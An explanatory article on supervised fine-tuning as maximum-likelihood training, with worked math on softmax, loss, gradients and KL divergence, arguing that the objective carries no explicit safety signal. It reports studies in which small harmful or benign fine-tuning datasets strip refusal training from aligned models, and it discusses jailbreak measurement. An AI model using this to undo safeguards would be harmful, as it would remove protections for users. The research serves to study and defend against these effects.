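# Supervised fine-tuning as maximum-likelihood training, and why it carries no explicit safety signal

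## How a language model becomes an assistant and is then adapted to a domain

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on prompts paired with example responses. It is maximum-likelihood training, which means it adjusts the model to make the example responses more probable. AI companies use SFT as one step in turning a text predictor into a chat assistant. Their customers and many researchers then use it again to make the assistant better at a specialty such as medicine or telecommunications. Since 2023, researchers have reported that this second use can make the assistant less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training data contain nothing harmful.

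### From raw text to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, appending it and repeating. The input text is the prompt, and the tokens the model appends are the response. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned.

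A language model's weights start out random. In pretraining, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers feed the model large collections of text and train it to predict each token from the ones before. The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a base model continuing an instruction as if it were a passage of text. Base models also reproduce the patterns of their training text indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse. They learn information that could help someone do harm, and nothing in pretraining trains them to withhold it.

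Instruction tuning comes next and is the first use of SFT. Developers collect instructions, write or generate a good target response to each, and train the model to reproduce those responses. To teach safety, they include harmful requests with refusals as the target responses.

Preference training usually follows. People, or in some pipelines another AI model, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these comparisons. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Unlike an SFT example, which contains only a response to imitate, a preference pair also contains a response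 to move away from.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5, which includes an SFT stage followed by reinforcement learning. For SFT, a reasoning model answers a prompt with the relevant safety policy attached, and a judge model filters out unsafe answers. Each training example pairs the remaining reasoning and answer with the original prompt, without the policy. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe response receives zero reward however helpful it is.

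The order of steps varies somewhat. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, adds safety material in a newer stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. The goal is always an aligned model, which is helpful and refuses harmful requests. Much of the research on fine-tuning uses small, older aligned models whose weights anyone can download, especially Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from 2023, which went through instruction tuning and repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data.

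Training a model on something new can make it lose some of its earlier abilities, which is called forgetting. Developers saw this early on in their own pipelines, when preference training lowered scores on some public language tests, an effect known as the alignment tax. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that mixing pretraining updates into the preference training reduced these drops in score.

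### Adapting the assistant to a domain

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual sequence as pretraining, then alignment, then fine-tuning of the aligned model on a domain-specific dataset. The original developer is often not involved in the last step. Customers and researchers can download an open-weight model and train it on their own machines, or they can upload a dataset to a company that trains the model for them and keeps the weights private.

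The second route has narrowed. In May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs either. Companies are still interested in adapting models, however. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, lists Thomson Reuters, Cisco and Reddit among those exploring extensive customisation. Thomson Reuters began by lightly fine-tuning commercial models, which improved the targeted tasks but worsened other capabilities. This is another example of forgetting, though one unrelated to safety. The company now starts from an open-weight model, continues its pretraining on company data and then runs several stages of post-training.

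Domain data are mostly mundane. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on questions about telecom standards. A typical prompt is a question about which frequency bands the 5G standard defines, and the target response lists two ranges, 410 MHz to 7.125 GHz and 24.25 to 52.6 GHz. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems and ChatDoctor, a collection of medical conversations.

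People writing such a dataset have little reason to include harmful requests, so it contains no refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, specify in their definition of benign fine-tuning that the dataset has no harmful content and "no refusal demonstrations". Djuhera and colleagues observe that telecom datasets generally lack safety prompts.

Developers of some specialised models instead started from a base model, continued pretraining on domain documents, and only then added instruction tuning. Djuhera and colleagues examined two telecom models built this way, whose instruction data contained no explicit safety examples. If such a model answers harmful requests, it may never have learned to refuse them, whereas the puzzle about fine-tuning concerns models that had already learned to refuse.

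### Training settings

Training consists of many small updates. For each one, the software takes a few examples, called a batch, computes whether to raise or lower each weight to make the target responses more probable, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

These settings differ a good deal between studies. For their telecom runs, Djuhera and colleagues used batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.0001 and two to five epochs. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on general-purpose instructions with batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a single epoch. In another experiment, they used ten deliberately harmful examples in one batch for five epochs, or five updates in all. Customers of a hosted service may control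 only some of these settings. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* offers fields for the number of epochs, a learning rate multiplier and an adapter size, which is a setting for a method called LoRA.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In place of a d × k weight matrix W, it uses W + γAB, where A is d × r, B is r × k, γ is a scaling factor, and r is far smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, and full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality. The model's behaviour can still change under LoRA, because the added matrices change what each adapted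 layer computes.

### How researchers score safety

To find out whether fine-tuning has affected refusals, researchers put a fixed list of harmful prompts to the model before and after. A judge, human or automatic, decides for each response whether the model complied. The headline number is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = harmful prompts with a response judged unsafe ÷ all harmful prompts in the test

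The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised or engineered to get past a model's safety training. In fine-tuning studies, the "attack" is usually just the harmful request, stated plainly. An aligned model should score close to zero, so a rise is easy to see.

Four sets of prompts recur. AdvBench comes from earlier work on jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues compiled the set now known as HEx-PHI, and Lyu and colleagues made DirectHarm4, often shortened to DirectHarm. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the fourth set, StrongREJECT.

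| Test set | Prompts | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 520 | Direct harmful instructions, generated by a language model |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit |
| DirectHarm4 | 400 | Direct requests in 4 categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Detailed questions with checkable answers, in 6 categories |

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on the choice of prompt set. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 prompts, so its coverage is narrower than its size suggests. Lyu and colleagues tested the same Llama-2-7b-Chat weights, before any fine-tuning, with five prompt templates (the fixed text that surrounds a user's request). On AdvBench, the model complied with at most one of the 520 prompts under any template. On DirectHarm4, its ASR ranged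 from 0% with Meta's recommended safety instructions in the template to 16.25% with a template that lacked both these instructions and the usual chat markers.

Judges also make errors. The crudest kind searches the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as a successful attack. For example, Qi and colleagues asked a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, and it wrote an article concluding that the evidence shows no link. Phrase matching flagged the article as harmful because it contained no refusal. GPT-4, their other judge, received the usage policy, the request, the response and a scoring guide, and gave the article 1, the lowest score on a 5-point harm scale. Even before fine-tuning, phrase matching flagged 11.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, about twice the 5.5% that GPT-4 gave its top harm score.

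Souly and colleagues checked automatic judges against people, using 1,361 responses that human labellers had rated for harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the responses by 0.48 on average. Their own judge first asks whether the model refused and then how specific and convincing the response was:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A rambling or empty response thus scores near zero even though the model did not refuse. This judge's average error was 0.01. The responses came from jailbreak experiments, where rambling is common, so the gap may be smaller for a fine-tuned model answering a plain question.

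A capable model is a better judge than a phrase list, but it can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with 6,442 human-verified labels on adversarial tests and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. Because the tests involved attacks, the result may not fully apply to plain requests. It is still a reason to doubt small differences in attack success rate when they come from a single model judge.

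Studies also differ in which responses they count. Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues count a response as a success only if it gets the top score of 5. Under the scoring guide of Qi and colleagues, a 4 already means explicitly prohibited content, so their rates leave out some plainly bad responses. Djuhera and colleagues report the share of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flags as unsafe.

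An ASR from one paper is therefore a poor basis for judging an ASR from another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two such rates support a conclusion about relative safety only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. The paper discusses prompt-based attacks and does not cover fine-tuning, but its reasoning applies there too. Fine-tuning studies mostly compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, with the same prompts, template and judge, and this comparison meets the standard fairly well.

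### Refusal and safety in the wider sense

Nearly all of these tests measure refusal or something close to it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful prompts, and that other researchers increasingly question this.

Yuan and colleagues give one reason for the doubt. They asked o3, an OpenAI model that had learned to refuse, for the technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered fully when the request was worded as a dry engineering problem, but refused when a slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information. The refusal depended on the wording of the request, although the danger lay in the content of the response. They instead train the model to keep its output within the policy, which may mean giving general guidance without the operational detail.

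Refusal rates tell us even less about the safety of specialised models. A medical assistant that recommends the wrong dose to an honest patient is unsafe, but testing it with harmful requests won't reveal the error. Qi and colleagues left tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions out of their test set, HEx-PHI, because the models already complied with most such requests, even though OpenAI's policy restricted them. A low score on HEx-PHI is therefore no evidence that a model gives sound medical or legal advice. When a study in this field reports that fine-tuning reduced "safety", it almost always means that the model refused fewer harmful requests.

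To explain that narrower loss, we need to know what information about safety the last training step gives the model. The model had learned to refuse from examples of refusals and from comparisons between better and worse responses, and the domain dataset contains neither.

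## How maximum-likelihood fine-tuning works, token by token

An SFT example affects the model's weights through a single number, the likelihood loss, computed from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the target response. Each update aims to lower this loss. Pretraining uses the same loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Post-training* that SFT counts as supervised because each instruction comes with a correct response, which ordinary pretraining text lacks.

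### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a language model outputs a score, also called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_j = exp(z_j) ÷ Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_j is the score of token j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

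Take a toy medical model with a vocabulary of four tokens: "four", "two", "tablets" and a marker that ends the response. The prompt asks for the usual dose of some medicine. The target response is "two tablets", followed by the end marker. Before training, the model computes these values for the first token of the response:

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| four | 1.609 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
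| two | 0.916 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| tablets | 0.405 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| end marker | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Adding the same number to all four scores wouldn't change the probabilities, because it would multiply every exponential by the same factor. Only the differences between scores matter, as the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* points out. "Four" scores 0.693 more than "two", and exp(0.693) is about 2, so "four" is about twice as probable. The probabilities must also add up to 1, so making one token more probable makes at least one other less probable.

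### The loss for a whole response

Write x for the prompt and y_1, y_2, …, y_T for the tokens of the target response. The probability that the model generates exactly this response is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1..y_{T−1})

This is the chain rule of probability. Each factor depends on everything before it, so the rule doesn't assume that the tokens are independent. Suppose the toy model gives "two" a probability of 0.25, then "tablets" 0.6 after "two", then the end marker 0.8 after "two tablets". The probability of the whole response is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12.

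The best weights are those that make the target responses most probable, but products of this kind soon become too small to handle. A 500-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the best weights unchanged, because the logarithm always rises with the probability. Training software conventionally minimises, so the sign flips, which gives the formula in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) and most other papers on SFT:

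L = − Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1..y_{t−1})

The logarithms are natural. For the toy response, the three terms are 1.386, 0.511 and 0.223, which sum to a likelihood loss of 2.120, or −log 0.12. The loss for a dataset is the sum of the losses of its examples.

Software often divides the sum by the number of tokens. For a single example, this only rescales the loss. But when examples differ in length, a plain sum gives a long response more influence than a short one, while averaging within each response weights the responses equally.

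The end marker is a target token like any other, so SFT also teaches the model when to stop. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook The RLHF Book, suggests an exercise in which the reader fine-tunes a small base model and prints its answers to fixed prompts every 50 updates. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred updates it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

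### Masking the prompt

The sum in L covers only the response. The software feeds the prompt to the model as input but leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, which is called masking. The model therefore gets no direct training in predicting what users write. According to the RLHF Book, the loss for a conversation with several turns commonly includes either the assistant's last turn only or all of the assistant's turns, but none of the user's.

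Masking the prompt tokens is a convention that maximum likelihood does not require. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) puts one weight on the prompt tokens and another on the response tokens, and ordinary SFT is the special case where these weights are 0 and 1. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tested a range of prompt weights on datasets with short responses. Small weights, from 0.01 to 0.5, worked better on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while weights near 1 worked better for long answers. The prompt weight evidently affects what the model learns, although OpenAI had removed the setting from its fine-tuning service by the time Huerta-Enochian and Ko wrote.

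### Training on the example's own prefix

The second factor in the toy product is the probability of "tablets" after "two", even though the model would start with "four" half the time if it were generating the response itself. At every position during training, the software gives the model the preceding tokens of the target response, whatever the model would have generated. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing in their textbook chapter *Large Language Models*.

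Teacher forcing follows from the formula, since the probability of the target response depends only on how probable each token is given the target tokens before it. It also takes little compute, because the whole response is known in advance and the software can calculate the loss at all positions in one pass, without generating anything.

The drawback is that training differs from use. When the model answers a real user, it continues from its own tokens. If it begins with "four", it has to continue from an opening that this example never covered. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) calls SFT "off-policy" because the training text doesn't come from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning usually trains on responses that the model has just written itself.

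### What the loss is lowest for

The loss for one example is lowest when the model gives the target response a probability of 1. A dataset, however, may contain different responses to the same prompt. To see what SFT aims at then, write q(y | x) for the probability that whatever produced the data, perhaps a group of doctors or another AI model, would answer prompt x with response y. Averaged over many such responses, the loss is

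average loss = − Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x)

Subtracting and adding Σ_y q log q splits this into two parts:

average loss = − Σ_y q log q + Σ_y q log (q ÷ p)

The first part is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the responses are. It doesn't depend on p, so changing the model's weights can't affect it. The second part is the KL divergence from the data to the model, written KL(q ‖ p). It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are identical. Minimising the average loss is therefore the same as minimising this KL divergence. This is true whatever the quality of the responses, because q is just the distribution they came from.

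A flexible enough model minimises its average loss by matching the proportions in the data. Suppose 60% of the responses to the dose question begin with "two" and 40% with "four". The model gets the lowest average loss on the first token, 0.673, by giving "two" a probability of 0.6 and "four" 0.4. A model that gave them 0.9 and 0.1 would produce the majority answer more often, but its average loss would be 0.984. SFT therefore trains the model to reproduce disagreements in the data in proportion, rather than settle them in favour of the more common answer.

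Fine-tuning datasets often have only one response per prompt. The observed data for such a prompt have zero entropy, so the loss approaches zero as the probability of that response approaches 1. The loss never reaches zero, because softmax gives every token some probability as long as the scores are finite. *Softmax Regression* discusses the simpler case of a classifier that already gets every training example right. Scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further but doesn't change any of its decisions. SFT on a small dataset can behave in much the same way. Training then stops after the number of epochs the developer set, even though the loss could still go lower.

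A model may also be unable to match the data. For example, it might be unable to distinguish two prompts and so have to give both the same answer probabilities. If three quarters of the examples have the first prompt and the answer "two", and the rest have the second prompt and the answer "four", the loss is lowest when the model gives "two" a probability of 0.75 and "four" 0.25 for both prompts. More generally, maximum likelihood picks the available model with the smallest KL divergence from the data, as Strimmer Lab's statistics notes, *Principle of maximum likelihood*, explain. The resulting compromise depends on what this divergence penalises.

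### The two directions of KL divergence

Each term of KL(q ‖ p) is weighted by q, the probability of the response in the data. If a response is common in the data and the model gives it almost no probability, its term becomes very large. If a response never occurs in the data, its term is zero, whatever probability the model gives it. Giving probability to such responses raises the loss only indirectly, by leaving less for the responses that do occur.

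Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p log (p ÷ q)

The model's own probabilities are now the weights, so the large terms come from responses that the model gives often but the data rarely or never contain. A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the data contain answers A and B equally often, and answer C once in a hundred times. Neither of the two models below matches these frequencies.

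| | A | B | C | KL(data ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ data) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.18 |

The narrow model almost never gives B, which is half of what it should have learned, while the broad model gives C 40% of the time. The broad model scores much better on the measure that SFT minimises, but the narrow model scores better on the reverse measure.

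Lecture slides from the course Introduction to Machine Learning call the forward direction, KL(q ‖ p), mass-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. The University of Edinburgh's *Variational objectives and KL Divergence* explains that a single bell curve fitted to a complicated distribution using the reverse measure usually fits only one peak.

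Both divergences are zero when the model matches the data exactly, so the direction doesn't change the ideal solution. The direction matters when the model can't match the data exactly, or when training stops before it does. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common form of reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, though researchers dispute whether this explains why SFT often causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

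### The gradient

To lower the loss, the software needs to know how it responds to a small change in each score. These rates of change make up the gradient. At a single position, with target token y, substituting the softmax formula into −log p_y gives

loss = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_y

Differentiating the first part with respect to z_j gives exp(z_j) ÷ Σ_k exp(z_k), which is just p_j. The second part contributes −1 if j is the target token and nothing otherwise. So the gradient is

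- p_y − 1 for the target token
- p_j for every other token

The gradient is the model's predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 for the target token and a 0 everywhere else. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) call this list a one-hot target in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. They point out that it treats each observed token as the only correct one, even though another wording would often have worked just as well.

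One-hot targets are consistent with the earlier result that the best model reproduces a 60/40 split, because the gradients from different examples cancel. When the model gives "two" a probability of 0.6, the gradient for "two" is −0.4 in each example with "two" and +0.6 in each example with "four". Weighted by how often the examples occur, these come to −0.24 and +0.24. Each example on its own moves the model towards certainty in its answer, and examples with a different answer offset that movement. If a dataset holds only one kind of answer to a prompt, no examples offset it.

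### One update by hand

In the toy example, the target token "two" has a probability of 0.25, so its loss is −log 0.25 = 1.386 and its gradient is −0.75. The gradients for the other three tokens are simply their probabilities. An update moves each score against its gradient, because that is the direction in which the loss falls. With a step size of 1, the new score is the old score minus the gradient:

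| Token | Old score | Gradient | New score | Old probability | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| four | 1.609 | +0.50 | 1.109 | 0.50 | 0.288 |
| two | 0.916 | −0.75 | 1.666 | 0.25 | 0.503 |
| tablets | 0.405 | +0.15 | 0.255 | 0.15 | 0.123 |
| end marker | 0 | +0.10 | −0.100 | 0.10 | 0.086 |

Exponentiating the new scores gives 3.033, 5.293, 1.291 and 0.905, and dividing each by their sum, 10.521, gives the new probabilities. The probability of "two" has doubled and its loss has dropped to 0.687. Among the other tokens, "four" had the highest probability before the step and lost the most. A second step of the same size would start from a gradient of about −0.50 and raise the probability of "two" only to 0.67.

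Each update raises the target token's score and lowers all the others, but it can still raise the probability of a token that isn't the target. *SRFT* (2025), a paper on combining SFT with reinforcement learning, describes the update as raising the target's probability and lowering that of all other tokens, which is not always true. Suppose the model had started out nearly certain of the wrong answer, with 0.90 on "four", 0.05 on the target "two", 0.03 on "tablets" and 0.02 on the end marker. The same kind of step would cut "four" to 0.67 and raise "two" to 0.24, but it would also raise "tablets" to 0.054 and the end marker to 0.036. The scores of those last two fall slightly, but the score of "four" falls much more, so their share of the total probability grows.

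Actual training changes the weights from which the model computes the scores, not the scores themselves. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight is the sum, over all tokens and positions, of each score's gradient times the effect of that weight on the score. The steps are also far smaller. The RLHF Book gives the peak learning rates for OLMo 2, an open model, as 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, an update that makes "two" more probable here can also change the scores for other prompts.

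### Where the gradient is large

The size of the target token's gradient is 1 minus its probability, so it depends on how unexpected the token was:

| Probability of target token | Loss | Gradient for its score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 9.210 | −0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | −0.99 |
| 0.25 | 1.386 | −0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | −0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.01 |

Tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty contribute almost nothing to the gradient, while unlikely tokens contribute a lot, up to a limit. A token with probability 0.0001 has twice the loss of one with probability 0.01, but its gradient is nearly the same size.

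*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the gradient in another form, as the gradient of the target token's probability divided by that probability. For the scores, the division cancels a matching factor of p, so low-probability tokens don't produce enormous gradients. At a probability of 0.01, the token's probability changes with its own score at a rate of p(1 − p), or 0.0099. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies this by 100, which gives 0.99, as in the table. The effect on the weights is harder to predict because it also depends on how strongly each weight affects the scores, and many training programs rescale the gradient before applying it.

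Much of a typical response is predictable once it is under way, so a few surprising tokens can account for most of the gradient. These may be technical terms that the model had not connected with the question, but they may just as well be an unusual opening, a formatting habit or a typing error. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, see this concentration of the gradient as the source of both the strength and the fragility of SFT. The correction is equally strong whether a token has low probability because the model lacks knowledge that the example supplies or because the example is wrong and the model has good reason to expect something else.

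Several variants of SFT weight tokens differently to reduce the damage. One of them, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, so very unlikely tokens barely count. This protects the model from errors in the data, but it also slows the learning of anything new. Li and colleagues show that non-negative weights can strengthen or weaken the move towards a target token, but can't turn it into a move away.

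In the toy dataset, the correct dose was two tablets. If the person writing the example had typed "four" by mistake, the software would have computed a loss of 0.693 and a gradient of −0.50, and made "four" more probable. The calculation uses only the model's probabilities and the next token in the example, and neither indicates which dose is safe.

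## Why the objective contains nothing about safety

What holds for the dose example holds for SFT in general. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, follow the formula for the SFT loss with the remark "No explicit safety signal or conditioning is provided". An explicit safety signal is a term, label or input in training that tells safe responses from unsafe ones. The argument that SFT lacks one has four steps:

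1. The loss depends only on the probability of the target response, whatever that response contains.
2. Training includes no responses to avoid and no scale of harm.
3. No input marks a prompt as safe or unsafe.
4. The loss places no constraint on prompts outside the data.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, made a related point about pretraining. It argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". SFT replaces the web pages with chosen examples but keeps the same loss, so any gain in safety has to come from the examples.

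### The same formula for refusals and harmful answers

Suppose a dataset pairs a question about breaking into a neighbour's car with a refusal, and someone replaces the refusal with working instructions. If x is the question, the loss for this example changes from −log p(refusal | x) to −log p(instructions | x), which is the same calculation on different tokens.

The value of the loss does change. An aligned model might give the exact wording of the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the instructions a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the losses would be 1.6 and 20.7. This gap reflects only what earlier training made probable, so it is not a safety signal, even though the harmful answer has the higher loss. SFT reduces a high loss by making the target more probable. In a model without safety training, the instructions could easily have the lower loss.

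Another way to test the claim is to label every example in a dataset as safe or unsafe. The labels don't appear in the formula, so reversing all of them would leave the loss, the gradients and the trained model unchanged.

Qi and colleagues used the same formula for three kinds of data: harmful requests with harmful answers, ten examples that contained no toxic text but trained the model to put obedience first, and ordinary instruction data. With the explicitly harmful data, 10 to 100 examples were enough to remove most of the safety training from Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

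One objection is that developers use SFT to teach refusals. Guo and colleagues define the aligned model in their study as the product of SFT or DPO. Djuhera and colleagues showed that SFT can teach safer behavior by fine-tuning three chat models on 1,000 safety examples that pair harmful requests with safe responses. On DirectHarm4, the share of unsafe responses fell from 11.3% to 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 18.2% to 7.5% for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct.

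In these cases the safety signal is in the data. Someone decided that a harmful request should be refused and wrote a refusal as the target response. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write and rank responses, and the SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. Minimising the loss trained the model to follow the contractors' judgements, and the same loss trained models to follow the opposite judgements in Qi and colleagues' harmful datasets. A telecom dataset with no harmful requests contains no such judgements, so the safety signal is missing from both the data and the objective.

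### Errors without a scale of harm

Maximum likelihood does not distinguish between serious errors, such as making up facts, and trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives both examples and cites this as one reason for training summarisation models on human preferences.

The medical model from the last section shows how far this can go. Give it a slightly different vocabulary, in which the dose can be "two", "2" or "twenty". The target token is "two", and two versions of the model compute these probabilities:

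| | two | 2 | twenty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.916 |
| Second version | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.916 |

The first version gives the correct dose 99% of the time, while the second gives ten times the correct dose more than half the time. Their losses are equal because the formula uses only the 0.40.

The next update would treat the two versions a little differently, because the gradient on each non-target token's score equals that token's probability. In the second version, "twenty" has a gradient of +0.59, so its score falls sharply. In the first version, the score of "2" falls just as sharply, although "2" is a good answer. The size of the correction to the overdose depends on how probable the model made it, not on the danger to the patient.

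The data also contain no examples of what to avoid. Raising the probability of good responses lowers the probability of others, because the softmax makes probabilities sum to one, but this indirect penalty may not fall on the bad responses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, therefore slightly overstate the problem when they argue that the likelihood loss has no mechanism for penalising bad responses while it raises the probability of good ones.

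Researchers trained OPT-350M, a small base model from Meta, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two responses. The probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and sometimes ended up higher.

Both responses can become more probable, even though probabilities must add up to 1. A prompt has an enormous number of possible continuations, and before training nearly all the probability lies on text that resembles neither response. Training on one polite, on-topic reply also makes other replies of that kind more probable, and everything else less probable.

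This experiment provides little direct evidence about refusals, because OPT-350M had no safety training to lose and a rejected response in HH-RLHF may just be the less helpful of the two. But it shows that imitating good responses isn't enough to suppress bad ones that resemble them.

### Reading SFT as reinforcement learning

Writing SFT as a form of reinforcement learning shows what its objective rewards. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction that raises the average reward, called the policy gradient:

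∇J = Σ_y p(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇log p(y | x)

Here J is the average reward, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the sum runs over all possible responses. A response contributes more if the model writes it often or if its reward is high.

SFT lowers the loss −log p(y* | x), where y* is the target response, so it moves the weights along ∇log p(y* | x). This can also be a sum over all responses. Let 1[y = y*] be 1 for the target response and 0 for every other response. Then

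−∇L = Σ_y 1[y = y*] × ∇log p(y | x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y | x) gives

−∇L = Σ_y p(y | x) × (1[y = y*] ÷ p(y | x)) × ∇log p(y | x)

This has the form of the policy gradient, and the middle factor is in the place of the reward:

- r(x, y) = 1 ÷ p(y | x) if y is the target response
- r(x, y) = 0 for any other response

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation, treating the 1 for a match as the reward and 1/p as a weight on it. In the original toy example, the target response "two tablets" had a probability of 0.12, so its weighted reward would be 8.33. "Twenty tablets", "2 tablets" and a refusal would all get nothing. If the target response were "twenty tablets", it would get the whole reward. The reward is for matching the example, whether or not the response is safe. By contrast, OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 included a safety score.

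This reading shouldn't be taken too literally, because the average reward stays at 1 whatever the model learns. The model writes "two tablets" with probability 0.12 and gets a reward of 8.33 when it does, which averages to 1. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the reward drops to 2 and the average is still 1. The two gradients match only if the software computes the reward before each update and treats it as a constant during that update. Li and colleagues accordingly describe their version as a surrogate for the gradient, which need not be the same objective, and Wu and colleagues call theirs solely a theoretical lens. The 1/p factor also doesn't produce enormous updates for rare responses, because the p in front cancels it, as it did for single tokens.

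The idea is older than chat assistants. *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction* (Tan, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and minus infinity for anything else. Its framework exponentiates the reward, which turns minus infinity into a weight of zero. As in the later version, a response that doesn't match contributes nothing to training, so the minus infinity doesn't act as a penalty.

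Reinforcement learning often subtracts a baseline from each response's reward, such as the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. The difference is called the advantage. A response with a below-average reward has a negative advantage, and training makes it less probable. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that SFT has an implicit baseline of zero and so treats every example as having "identical, maximal advantage". SFT therefore gives a careful answer and a reckless one equal weight if both are in the dataset.

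### No label on the prompt

Each term in the loss depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. In Qi and colleagues' notation, the prompt consists of a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's message. A developer could tag the prompt to mark the example as safe or unsafe, as some variants of SFT do, but standard SFT doesn't require this.

Including the same general instruction to be safe in every example would not add a safety signal to the objective, because an input that never varies can't distinguish one example from another. The instruction might still influence the model's behaviour, but only because of what the model had already learned about such instructions.

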